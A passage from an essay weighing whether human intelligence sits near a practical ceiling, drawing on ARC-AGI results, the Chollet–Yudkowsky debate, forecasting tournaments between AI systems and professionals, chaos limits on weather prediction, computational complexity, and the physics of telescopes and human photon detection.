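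Memory mattered more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condense long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) still shows a large gap between the two set-ups. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 per cent when it keeps its reasoning, but 70.3 per cent in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it writes. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2 per cent. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so letting the model keep its reasoning arguably makes the comparison fairer.

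By September 2026 a machine had passed the typical human player at what version 3 measures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote the mechanics of each game as compact logical rules, in a shorthand it had invented, and used them to plan its moves instead of trying everything.

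This changes less for Chollet's argument than one might expect, partly because the early results supported it less than they seemed to. A machine's failure shows that people are better than that machine, but not how much better than people a system could be. The new results give some evidence of that, because they show that a typical player takes at least twice as many moves as necessary to master an unfamiliar game.

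Chollet still has a defence, because his definition counts more than moves in a game. The score for version 3 ignores reasoning between moves and everything the model learned beforehand. A large language model starts with knowledge from trillions of words, and for the two older versions it may have trained on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, given only grids of numbers, referred to the numbers by the colours the puzzles assign to them, although nobody had told it which colours those were. Under the 2019 definition, skill gained this way comes at least partly from preparation rather than intelligence, like Ben's with his strategy book.

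Models that start from nothing are a better test of the ratio, and they do much worse. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles. It scored 44 per cent on version 1 and 7 per cent on version 2. Faisal reports that a later model, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on version 2's public leaderboard. But adults don't start from nothing either. They have decades of experience and a brain that evolution has adapted to a world of objects and goals, and both belong in the denominator. Nobody has measured either convincingly. People may well have a better ratio than today's machines, but that would not show how close they are to an ideal learner.

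People are still far more energy-efficient than AI. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a cent's worth of electricity in a 90-minute session, while GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000. The run covered more games than a session does, and its cost included more than electricity, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Where people might be close to perfect

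Smith makes a narrower claim, and the ARC results are weaker evidence against it. In a post about a year before Chollet's, he suggested that people specialize in a few kinds of thinking: finding patterns in sparse data, combining them into intuition and judgement, and putting the result into words. He thought people might be close to the theoretical maximum at these and at little else. If so, machines could far surpass people in mathematics without ever giving much better advice about everyday matters such as lunch. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but sounds like "a fairly smart normal dude" when he talks about restaurants or films.

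Evolution gives this version some support. People have needed to judge companions and act on limited evidence in every generation, but they have done advanced mathematics for only a few centuries. Bostrom thinks that people have dedicated neural machinery for language and social life but not for engineering. Natural selection could have brought language, social judgment and reasoning from limited evidence close to their limit, while leaving mathematics and engineering far below it.

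The lunch example is weak evidence, however. Tao has spent decades on mathematics and presumably much less time on restaurants, so his advice about lunch might be ordinary because he has had no more preparation than most people. Excellent advice would also be hard to recognize, since someone who enjoys a meal can't tell whether the adviser chose the best of two hundred restaurants or just a good one. A fair test would compare advisers' predictions of how much a particular person will enjoy each of a hundred meals with that person's ratings. People often misjudge even what they themselves will enjoy, which suggests that there is room for improvement.

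Smith also describes how Chollet could be wrong. Some regularities in the world may be too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to another. Smith calls these "cloud laws" and thinks human language may follow them, since researchers spent decades looking for its simple principles with little success before language models learned to write fluently. If much of nature works this way, a mind that takes in more of the pattern at once could discover things that no group of people would find by passing short messages to one another.

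In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to Chollet's posts, Towell accepts that learning from few examples has an upper bound and that people are close to it. He argues that human intelligence is near an optimum only "in the dimensions evolution tested". His evidence includes protein folding. A protein's shape depends on thousands of parts interacting at once, far more than a person can relate in working memory. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts these shapes, a problem people had failed to solve in decades of work with supercomputers. AlphaFold learned from a large number of known proteins, so its success doesn't refute the claim about sparse data. It does show that the claim is narrow, because someone can learn very well from five examples and still be unable to use a hundred thousand.

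Towell also says that the "no free lunch" theorem guarantees his conclusion. The theorem states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, and he infers that human intelligence must be poor at some of them. Chollet himself had used the same theorem nine years earlier to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

### The 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky

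Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argued against the idea that a machine slightly more capable than people would design better machines until machines far surpassed people. Yudkowsky quoted most of it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of the exchange concerns how fast AI might improve, but several passages bear on whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level.

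The essay held that every intelligent system is specialized, so that an octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus and a human at the problem of being human. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over all possible worlds, nearly all of which contain no patterns. The real world has plenty, and in it some learners are plainly more general than others. He compared four ways of predicting a series of coin flips:

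- A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is perfect for one particular coin and useless for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After four heads and no tails, that is five in six. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, but it ignores the order of the flips. If heads, tails, tails repeats for ever, it settles on one in three.
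- A person notices the repetition and soon predicts every flip.
- Solomonoff induction, an ideal learner that no ordinary computer could run, would find any pattern that a short enough program can produce.

This means the theorem can't be used to argue for a ceiling at the human level, and it also weakens Towell's use of the theorem. Human intelligence may be poor only at problems that never come up. Yudkowsky's list ranks a learner above people, but it doesn't show how many practically important patterns people miss. Chollet's later claim about the ball could be true even if everything on the list is right.

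Chollet also argued from exceptional people. If the brain determined how well someone solves problems, he wrote, people with extremely high IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky answered that human brains all share one design, with small differences in size and parts. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that doesn't show that people can't reach the Moon. The reply works because differences within a species show only what that species' design can do.

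Chollet also suggested that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, and that this may be why very intelligent people are more prone to some mental illnesses. Yudkowsky replied that even if they are, any biological system becomes less reliable outside the range evolution prepared it for. A very clever chimpanzee might have the same trouble, although chimpanzees are nowhere near the limit of intelligence.

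Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as positive evidence that there is room above human intelligence. After three days of playing the board game Go against itself, the program surpassed everything people knew about the game. This is strong evidence about skill, since it shows that centuries of effort by a whole civilization can end well short of the maximum, but it is weak evidence about Chollet's ratio. The program played millions of games in those three days, many more than a human master plays in a lifetime, so it learned much less from each game than people do.

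Finally, the essay argued that the environment sets a "hard limit" on individual intelligence, since a superhuman brain in a human body would have only the opportunities that other people have. Yudkowsky agreed that physics must eventually limit any mind, but denied that this makes the limit close or reassuring. He called this inference "bounded, therefore harmless" and gave the counterexample of a supernova, which is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

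### Language as a one-off gain

Yudkowsky's replies repeatedly rely on the distance between people and chimpanzees, and so do Bostrom and Wait But Why. If a modest change to an ape's brain produced spacecraft, another change might produce something equally far beyond people. *How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay labelled "free speculation", questions how much of that distance is intelligence at all. Its scenario runs like this:

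1. Humans can use complex language and no other species can.
2. Language lets people exchange ideas and build up knowledge over generations, which would give any species an enormous advantage.
3. So people might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates and still be the only ones to reach space.
4. A species can acquire language only once, so another step up in intelligence need not bring a similar gain.

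The result would be "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". The essay mentions feral children, who grew up without human company and reportedly solved problems little better than animals do. This evidence is poor, as the author later accepts in the comments. Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation, had an estimated mental age of five to eight at 14, but she had also suffered severe abuse. The scenario doesn't depend on these cases, because it assumes only that language is a great advantage by itself.

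One commenter doubts that language and intelligence can be separated so neatly, and asks whether a monkey with perfect communication and no other improvement could learn calculus. If it couldn't, much of the human lead comes from intelligence. A second objection is that human language may be a primitive way of sharing knowledge. Teachers struggle to bring a student up to their own level, whereas a machine can copy itself. The author agrees that copying would give machines great power, but distinguishes machines winning through copying and speed from each machine thinking far better than any person.

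In the comments, the author also gives a reason why the human brain might be near an optimum. Any method of learning from data must need some minimum amount of computation, and the brain may be within a modest factor of that minimum for most of the tasks that matter. Another reader replies that writing software and proving theorems are too new for evolution to have optimized people for them, and that even experts are bad at them. For example, a 2000 paper in *Nature* explained why a simple component called the ReLU would be useful in neural networks, but AI researchers overlooked it for about a decade before it became standard.

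The author answers that this falls short of what the available information would allow, but perhaps not of what any feasible computation could achieve. No computer can solve the general problem of finding the simplest explanation of a body of data. Any reasoner with a great deal to read must skim most of it, and will miss things that look obvious afterwards. That is a fair defence of the researchers who missed the paper, but the essay doesn't estimate how much less a better reader would miss.

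## The case that the world limits what more intelligence can achieve

A reasoner can learn from evidence only what the evidence contains, however carefully it reads. If most real problems come with little evidence, or if much of the outcome depends on chance, a mind far above the human level could have few uses for its extra ability. The practical ceiling would then be low even if the physical ceiling were very high. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay, examines the common assumption of "ample headroom" above people by imagining a mind with arbitrarily large computing power and memory. Any limit on that mind would also apply to every less capable one.

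The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a low practical ceiling in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They grant that machines far surpass people at chess, but attribute this to speed. They argue that few real tasks benefit from fast calculation as much as chess does, and that where one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part. They expect many other tasks to have a high irreducible error, meaning error that no reasoner could remove with the information available, and they think trained people are already close to that limit.

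Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions on this basis. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not do much better than people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. This prediction is harder to test. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but in the persuasion experiments they describe, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim or, at most, give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

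### What irreducible error means

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a party has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. A forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. One who says 60 per cent can expect 0.22. Even a perfect reasoner could expect no better than 0.21, which is less than 5 per cent below the second forecaster's score.

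The irreducible error of 0.21 applies only to what anyone could know today. By the eve of the election, new polls may have raised the chance to 95 per cent, which would bring the irreducible error below 0.05. Nobody can observe this error directly, because the election happens only once and its result doesn't reveal that the chance was 70 per cent. Over many questions, the best score that anyone has achieved gives a rough upper estimate of the irreducible error, and each forecaster who beats that score lowers the estimate. The fact that nobody has beaten people's best score yet is therefore not enough to show that people are already near the limit.

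Narayanan and Kapoor aren't sure how much to allow for well-known human faults such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. A better reasoner could correct poor calibration, so this caveat weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction more than they suggest.

### Reasoning between the facts

Clifford Sosin's 2026 essay *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In the passage that Noahpinion quotes, Sosin argues that people have only "a thin scatter of facts about the world" and that reasoning fills the space between them. A smarter reasoner fills it faster and better but produces no new facts. Sébastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality* summarizes the resulting division between fields. Reasoning alone can solve problems in law, programming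 and mathematics, where the rules are consistent, but in biology, materials science and economics somebody has to run the experiment, and discovery can go no faster than the experiments do.

Sosin is right that thinking can't replace all observation, but it can greatly reduce how much observation a problem needs. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium, that all are equally likely, and that a laboratory can test mixtures. Testing the compounds one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A better experimenter tests a mixture of half the compounds, uses the result to rule out half the candidates, and repeats this until one is left, which takes ten tests. No reasoner could reliably do it in fewer, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

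The ten tests can also run at the same time. The experimenter numbers the compounds in binary and makes one mixture for each digit, containing every compound with a 1 in that place. Each test then gives one digit of the right compound's number. If each test takes a year, this design reduces five centuries of work to one year. Real compounds interfere with one another and real tests give false results, so the saving is usually smaller. Even so, the example shows both a firm limit and much room to improve on ordinary practice.

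Sosin also says that only the universe could perfectly simulate the universe. This limits perfect prediction, which few tasks require. For example, an engineer can work out whether a bridge will hold a lorry without tracking the bridge's atoms.

### How chaos limits a forecast

Sometimes more data helps surprisingly little. Noahpinion connects Sosin's argument with chaos, in which a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error about the future. The weather is the standard example. Suppose that a forecaster starts with an error of *e* and that errors grow at a constant rate λ, so that after *t* days the error is *e* × exp(λ*t*). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size *E*. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

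T = (1/λ) ln(*E* / *e*)

If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring the atmosphere ten times as precisely increases the logarithm by ln 10, or about 2.3, which extends the forecast by 2.3 ÷ 0.35, or about 6.6 days. The next tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise.

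A more intelligent forecaster could use the same observations to estimate the current state of the weather more accurately, and could correct the forecasting model's faults, which the formula ignores. But λ is a property of the weather, so even great improvements in skill extend forecasts for a particular day only modestly. Averages are easier to predict, and chaos doesn't stop anyone from forecasting that Madrid will be hotter next July than next January.

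The formula sets no limit, since a precise enough measurement would allow a forecast of any length. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think the real atmosphere does have a limit. Air moves in eddies of every size, and errors grow faster in the small ones before spreading to the large ones. Measuring ever smaller eddies therefore adds less and less time to the forecast. If the first improvement gained a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, endless improvement would gain only two days. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect, because ordinary chaos, with its constant λ, has no such limit.

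Textbooks often put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks and credit Lorenz with the number. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the number instead to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Critics have objected that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out friction-like losses and the temperature contrasts that feed large storms, and Lorenz later accepted the criticism. Newer estimates vary with the method and what counts as a useful forecast.

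| Forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather, an AI model, in steps of 24 hours | 9.3 days |
| Mid-latitude weather, if today's starting errors were ten times smaller | About 15 days |
| Detailed simulations compared with near-identical copies of themselves | 17 days in mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Averages of many forecasts | About 23 days |
| GraphCast, another AI model, with starting conditions chosen in hindsight | 27.5 days |

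### What AI weather models have added

The last row comes from Vonich and Hakim's experiment. They started each GraphCast forecast from the standard record of the atmosphere at its starting time and compared the result with the weather that followed. They calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted the values slightly, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error ten days ahead by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent every time. In 61 of these cases, with a longer optimization, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

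This result is striking, but the method requires knowing the weather in advance. Chaos makes the task easier for someone who knows the outcome, because small changes to the starting conditions have large effects later and can steer the forecast towards that outcome. Some of the adjustments also compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. They conclude that suitable starting conditions exist, but leave open whether anyone could find them in time for a real forecast.

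They also suggest that errors in small eddies may affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case Lorenz's limit would be less strict than most meteorologists think. Another explanation, from Hassanzadeh and colleagues, is that AI models show so little of the butterfly effect because their training data leaves out most of the small, fast motions. The models therefore learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems, but not how quickly errors in them grow.

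Their evidence includes four versions of Pangu-Weather that differ in the length of each forecasting step. The 24-hour version stays useful for 9.3 days, and its errors grow slowly. The one-hour version's errors grow rapidly, much as they do in a physical simulation, but it stays useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may occur because the hourly version has to work from its own output more often. A simpler experiment avoids some of this difficulty. Hassanzadeh and colleagues took a set of equations that Lorenz devised, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, and trained twelve networks of the same design on different selections of the data. The network trained on all the variables at the shortest interval behaved most like the real system, but its error in forecasting the slow variables was about seven times that of the network trained on only the slow variables at the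 longest interval.

A forecaster can sometimes do better by ignoring detail, which the formula for T doesn't account for. But neither paper reports a forecast made without hindsight that stayed useful beyond two weeks. The case for a limit on day-to-day weather forecasting remains strong, though exactly where the limit lies is uncertain.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next, and such close matches are extremely rare. A neural network instead learns how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next, and it can apply what happened over one region to another. The estimate may have been right about the method it assumed, but it was a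 poor guide to the limits of better methods.

### Forecasting elections and other events

Political events have no known λ, so the only way to look for a limit is to compare forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest public comparison, ForecastBench. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on two kinds of question. Some concern the future values of published statistics, such as share prices or economic series. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often require judgment about a single event.

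The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points. The models had improved by 0.015 in the previous year, so the Institute expected them to catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, four months before the expected date, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

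Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison uses superforecasters' predictions from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute also acknowledges the problem. The newest models and the original superforecasters have no questions in common, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which becomes less reliable with time.

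Scores on market questions are also harder to interpret because entrants receive the current market price and could do quite well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer, compared all 527 entrants with the prices they had received. As of 11 August, 442 of those with enough settled questions had done worse than the price, and none had clearly done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Both may have scored near the price because they are excellent forecasters, or because they stay close to the market.

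Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the old baseline by running tournaments in which people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one team and the ten professionals into another. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did.

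| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so the bots may have been slightly better or noticeably worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, again found no significant difference between the teams. People still did well as individuals, with nine of the ten professionals beating every bot in spring and four doing so in summer.

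Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In a separate Metaculus contest open to both people and bots, bots held five of the top ten places that August, including first.

So far, the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has held up. Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for it is less certain. If both teams are close to the irreducible error, the bots should stop improving roughly where they are now. If they aren't, the bots may just be passing the human level as they improve, and the 2026 scores would look the same either way. Scores near zero for several more seasons, with much stronger models, would be good evidence for a shared limit.

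There is already some evidence that market forecasts can be improved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did slightly worse than the market consensus on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone. The gain shows that some of the market's error was avoidable, because the system must have had information the market lacked or weighed the shared information better on some questions. It doesn't show how much avoidable error remains.

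Even a little room for improvement could matter to someone who makes many forecasts. A person who wins 51 per cent of independent even-money bets has hardly any advantage in a single bet, but over 10,000 bets of the same size will come out ahead about 98 per cent of the time.

### Problems that take too long to solve

For some problems, all the information is available, but working out the answer takes too long. *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, an online essay, argues that this is true of scheduling and optimal planning, because the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It adds that if P ≠ NP, this limit applies to every possible reasoner.

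P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have the value specified for it. Checking one choice of values is easy, but there are 2ⁿ choices. If P = NP, computers could solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it.

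More speed helps a reasoner that has to try every combination of choices about as little as better measurements help a weather forecaster. A machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more variables, because each variable doubles the work and 2²⁰ is about a million. But P ≠ NP would not by itself mean that the problem is that hard. It would rule out methods whose time grows as a fixed power of *n*, the number of variables, while leaving open slower methods that still take far less time than 2ⁿ.

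The Exponential Time Hypothesis filled that gap with the stronger claim that any method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* greater than zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its internal models found the core of the algorithm without human input.

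The refutation removes support for any argument that even an ideal reasoner must face fully exponential searches in problems like 3-SAT. It also disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis, which researchers had used to argue that certain everyday methods were almost as fast as possible. One such method counts the fewest edits that turn one text into another, in time proportional to the square of the texts' length. A much faster method would have contradicted the stronger hypothesis. The standard method may still be close to the best, but that argument no longer supports the claim.

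The argument from P ≠ NP still holds, because the refutation doesn't give a method whose time grows as a fixed power of *n*. A better growth rate also doesn't necessarily make large problems practical. A method that took 2^√*n* steps would also contradict the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would still need about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ a second. Other limits don't depend on either conjecture. Mathematicians have proved, for instance, that no method can play a generalized form of chess perfectly on boards of every size in a time that grows as a fixed power of the size.

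These statements are all about the hardest cases, and practical problems are often easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and for 85,900 points the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. But in 2006 researchers found the shortest route for a problem of that size from chip manufacturing, and proved that it was the shortest. A delivery company can usually accept a route that is 1 per cent longer than the shortest.

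Complexity theory is also little help in judging how close people are to the limit. The same theorems apply to a child, a mathematician and any future machine, although the three can solve problems of very different sizes. Much of that difference comes from the methods they know. If one method takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes 1.3ⁿ, the second can solve problems more than 2.5 times as large in the same number of steps. Finding the better method takes intelligence, and as of October 2026 nobody had found a method for 3-SAT that avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

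### Better evidence and the power to act

Error is irreducible only relative to the information available, and an intelligent system can try to get more information. Noahpinion gives the example of refining rare earths, the metals in many magnets and electronic devices. Chinese companies have spent four decades accumulating small tricks that competitors find hard to copy. An American refinery could fill its plant with sensors, record what its workers do, and let an AI system suggest many small experiments. Many would fail, but each success would improve the next round. Noahpinion attributes this advantage to a machine's capacity for data rather than to its intelligence, but choosing which experiments to run also takes intelligence, as in the search through 1,000 compounds.

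A system that can act may not need a long forecast. Suppose again that errors double every two days. A forecaster predicting the outcome a month ahead will see the initial error grow more than 30,000 times. Someone who can measure and correct the system every day faces growth of only about 40 per cent between corrections. Pilots likewise adjust for each gust instead of predicting all of them before take-off, and a campaign manager who can't predict an election may still change its result by noticing early which voters are drifting away.

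Changing the course of events can take power over the world as well as intelligence. Nobody can yet push a hurricane off its course, and a campaign manager who adjusts a strategy faces rivals who adjust theirs. Some observations also take a fixed amount of time. Nobody, however intelligent, can observe a drug's ten-year effects on patients in less than ten years, though a good reasoner might find a change in the first month's blood tests that predicts them.

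## What the gap between human senses and instruments measures

Telescopes far outperform eyes, so the first step of the instrument argument holds for vision. But most of their advantage comes from their size and how long they collect light, which limits what it can show about intelligence. A pupil is about 7 millimetres wide after half an hour or more in the dark. A 10-metre mirror is about 1,430 times as wide and collects about two million times as much light, because the light entering a round opening grows with the square of its width.

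How much more light a telescope gathers than the human eye depends on the width of the pupil. The European Southern Observatory plans to start using its Extremely Large Telescope in 2029 and advertises it as gathering 100 million times more light than the eye. The telescope's mirror has an area of 978 square metres, so the figure is right for a pupil about 3.5 millimetres wide, as in ordinary lighting. The factor is about 25 million for a 7-millimetre pupil.

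Telescopes also gain a large advantage from exposure time. According to Science in School's *Harvesting light with the biggest eye on the sky*, the eye adds up light for only a few tenths of a second, while a telescope's camera can do so for hours. A larger collecting area can make up for a shorter exposure. The James Webb Space Telescope has 5.6 times the collecting area of the Hubble telescope, and it took 22 hours to record a galaxy cluster that took Hubble 122. The article also estimates that one very faint galaxy sends a photon, the smallest unit of light, to each square metre of the Earth about every 17 seconds. One of ESO's existing 8-metre telescopes collected more than 160,000 of these photons in 15 hours, whereas a 7-millimetre pupil would admit one every five days.

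Even that photon would have no effect, because it is infrared and the eye hardly responds to infrared light. Human vision covers wavelengths from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. Astronomers also observe radio waves many metres long and X-rays shorter than a nanometre, and people have no sense organ for either. This part of the gap can't be expressed as a ratio, and a larger eye of the same kind wouldn't narrow it.

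### Sharpness

Light spreads out slightly as it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens turns a star into a small disc. Max, in *Adaptive Optics*, gives the standard formula for the smallest angle at which two stars still look separate:

θ = 1.22 λ / *D*

Here λ is the wavelength, *D* is the width of the opening, and the angle θ is in radians. For green light of 550 nanometres and a daytime pupil of 3 millimetres, θ is 0.00022 radians, or 46 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). For a 10-metre mirror, it is 0.014 arcseconds, about 3,300 times finer. People with normal sight can separate details about 60 arcseconds apart, so the eye's resolution is close to the limit for an opening of its size.

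The atmosphere takes away most of the telescope's advantage in sharpness. Max puts the blurred image of a star at a good site at about 1 arcsecond across, and *Atmospheric Seeing and Adaptive Optics* (2010) gives a typical figure of 0.5. Without correction, a 10-metre telescope is therefore only about 60 to 120 times as sharp as the eye. Astronomers recover much of the lost sharpness with adaptive optics. A fast detector measures how the air has distorted the light of a nearby bright star, a computer works out the correction, and a flexible mirror changes shape to apply it, repeatedly as the air moves. The method is much easier in the infrared than in visible light. By Max's estimates, a 10-metre telescope in typical conditions needs a mirror with about 360 separately adjustable patches at a wavelength of 2.2 micrometres, but about 10,000 in visible light.

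A longer exposure can make up for a narrow aperture in collecting light, but not in separating two stars that have blurred together, because it mostly makes the blur brighter.

### Counting photons

Some living things work close to physical limits. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (Bialek, 2024) mentions insect eyes that are almost as sharp as diffraction permits, and bacteria that follow chemical traces so reliably that they must be counting every molecule that reaches them. Human night vision is the case with the most evidence.

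In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne showed dim flashes of blue-green light to people who had adapted to the dark. According to Pugh's 2018 retrospective, *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, the four main observers needed between 48 and 148 photons at the front of the eye to see 60 per cent of the flashes. Many of those photons never reached a light-sensitive cell, and nobody knew exactly how many. Hecht and his colleagues got round this with statistics. The number of photons that the eye absorbs from a flash varies randomly around an average *a*, and if a person needs at least *K* of them to see it, then

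P(seeing) = 1 − e^(−*a*) × (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*K*−1)/(*K*−1)!)

The larger *K* is, the more steeply the chance of seeing a flash rises with brightness. If one photon were enough, the flash would have to be 22 times brighter to raise that chance from 10 to 90 per cent, but if the eye needed six, it would have to be only three times brighter. Losing light inside the eye changes how bright every flash has to be, but it doesn't change this ratio. The observers' results fitted a *K* of 5 to 7. Since the flash fell on hundreds of rods, the cells responsible for night vision, hardly any rod could have absorbed two photons, so each rod that responded must have done so after absorbing just one.

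Later recordings confirmed this directly. *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina* (Rieke and Baylor, 1998) describes how researchers drew a single toad rod into a fine glass tube and measured its current during repeated dim flashes. The responses fell into separate groups for zero, one and two photons.

One rod can detect one photon, but the observers needed at least five because rods also produce false signals, or noise. Rods contain a pigment, rhodopsin, that changes shape when it absorbs light. Each molecule also does so by accident about once in 300 years, and with 100 million molecules, a human rod produces a false signal roughly every 90 seconds. Across hundreds of rods, false signals are common enough that a cautious observer has to wait for several signals at once. In a similar experiment in the 1940s, the Dutch researcher van der Velden tolerated more false alarms and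 found a threshold of two photons. The rate of false signals that researchers infer from people's answers is within a factor of two of the rate in single rods. Rieke and Baylor conclude that the nerve circuits behind the rods add almost no noise.

Whether a person can notice a single photon is less certain. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, tested three young men using a crystal that occasionally turns one ultraviolet photon into a pair. A camera detected one of the pair while the other travelled towards the eye. On each trial the subject heard two sounds 0.8 seconds apart, said which had come with light, and rated his confidence. The camera registered exactly one photon in 2,420 of the 30,767 trials. In those trials the subjects chose correctly 51.6 per cent of the time, barely distinguishable from guessing (*P* = 0.0545). In the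 242 trials where they felt most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time.

The overall score was low partly because few trials produced a real signal. The second photon reached the eye in only about 20 per cent of the selected trials, and Tinsley and colleagues estimate that the eye registers about 30 per cent of the photons that reach it, so only about 6 per cent of the trials produced a signal. An observer who noticed every signal and guessed on the rest would score 0.06 + 0.94/2, or 53 per cent.

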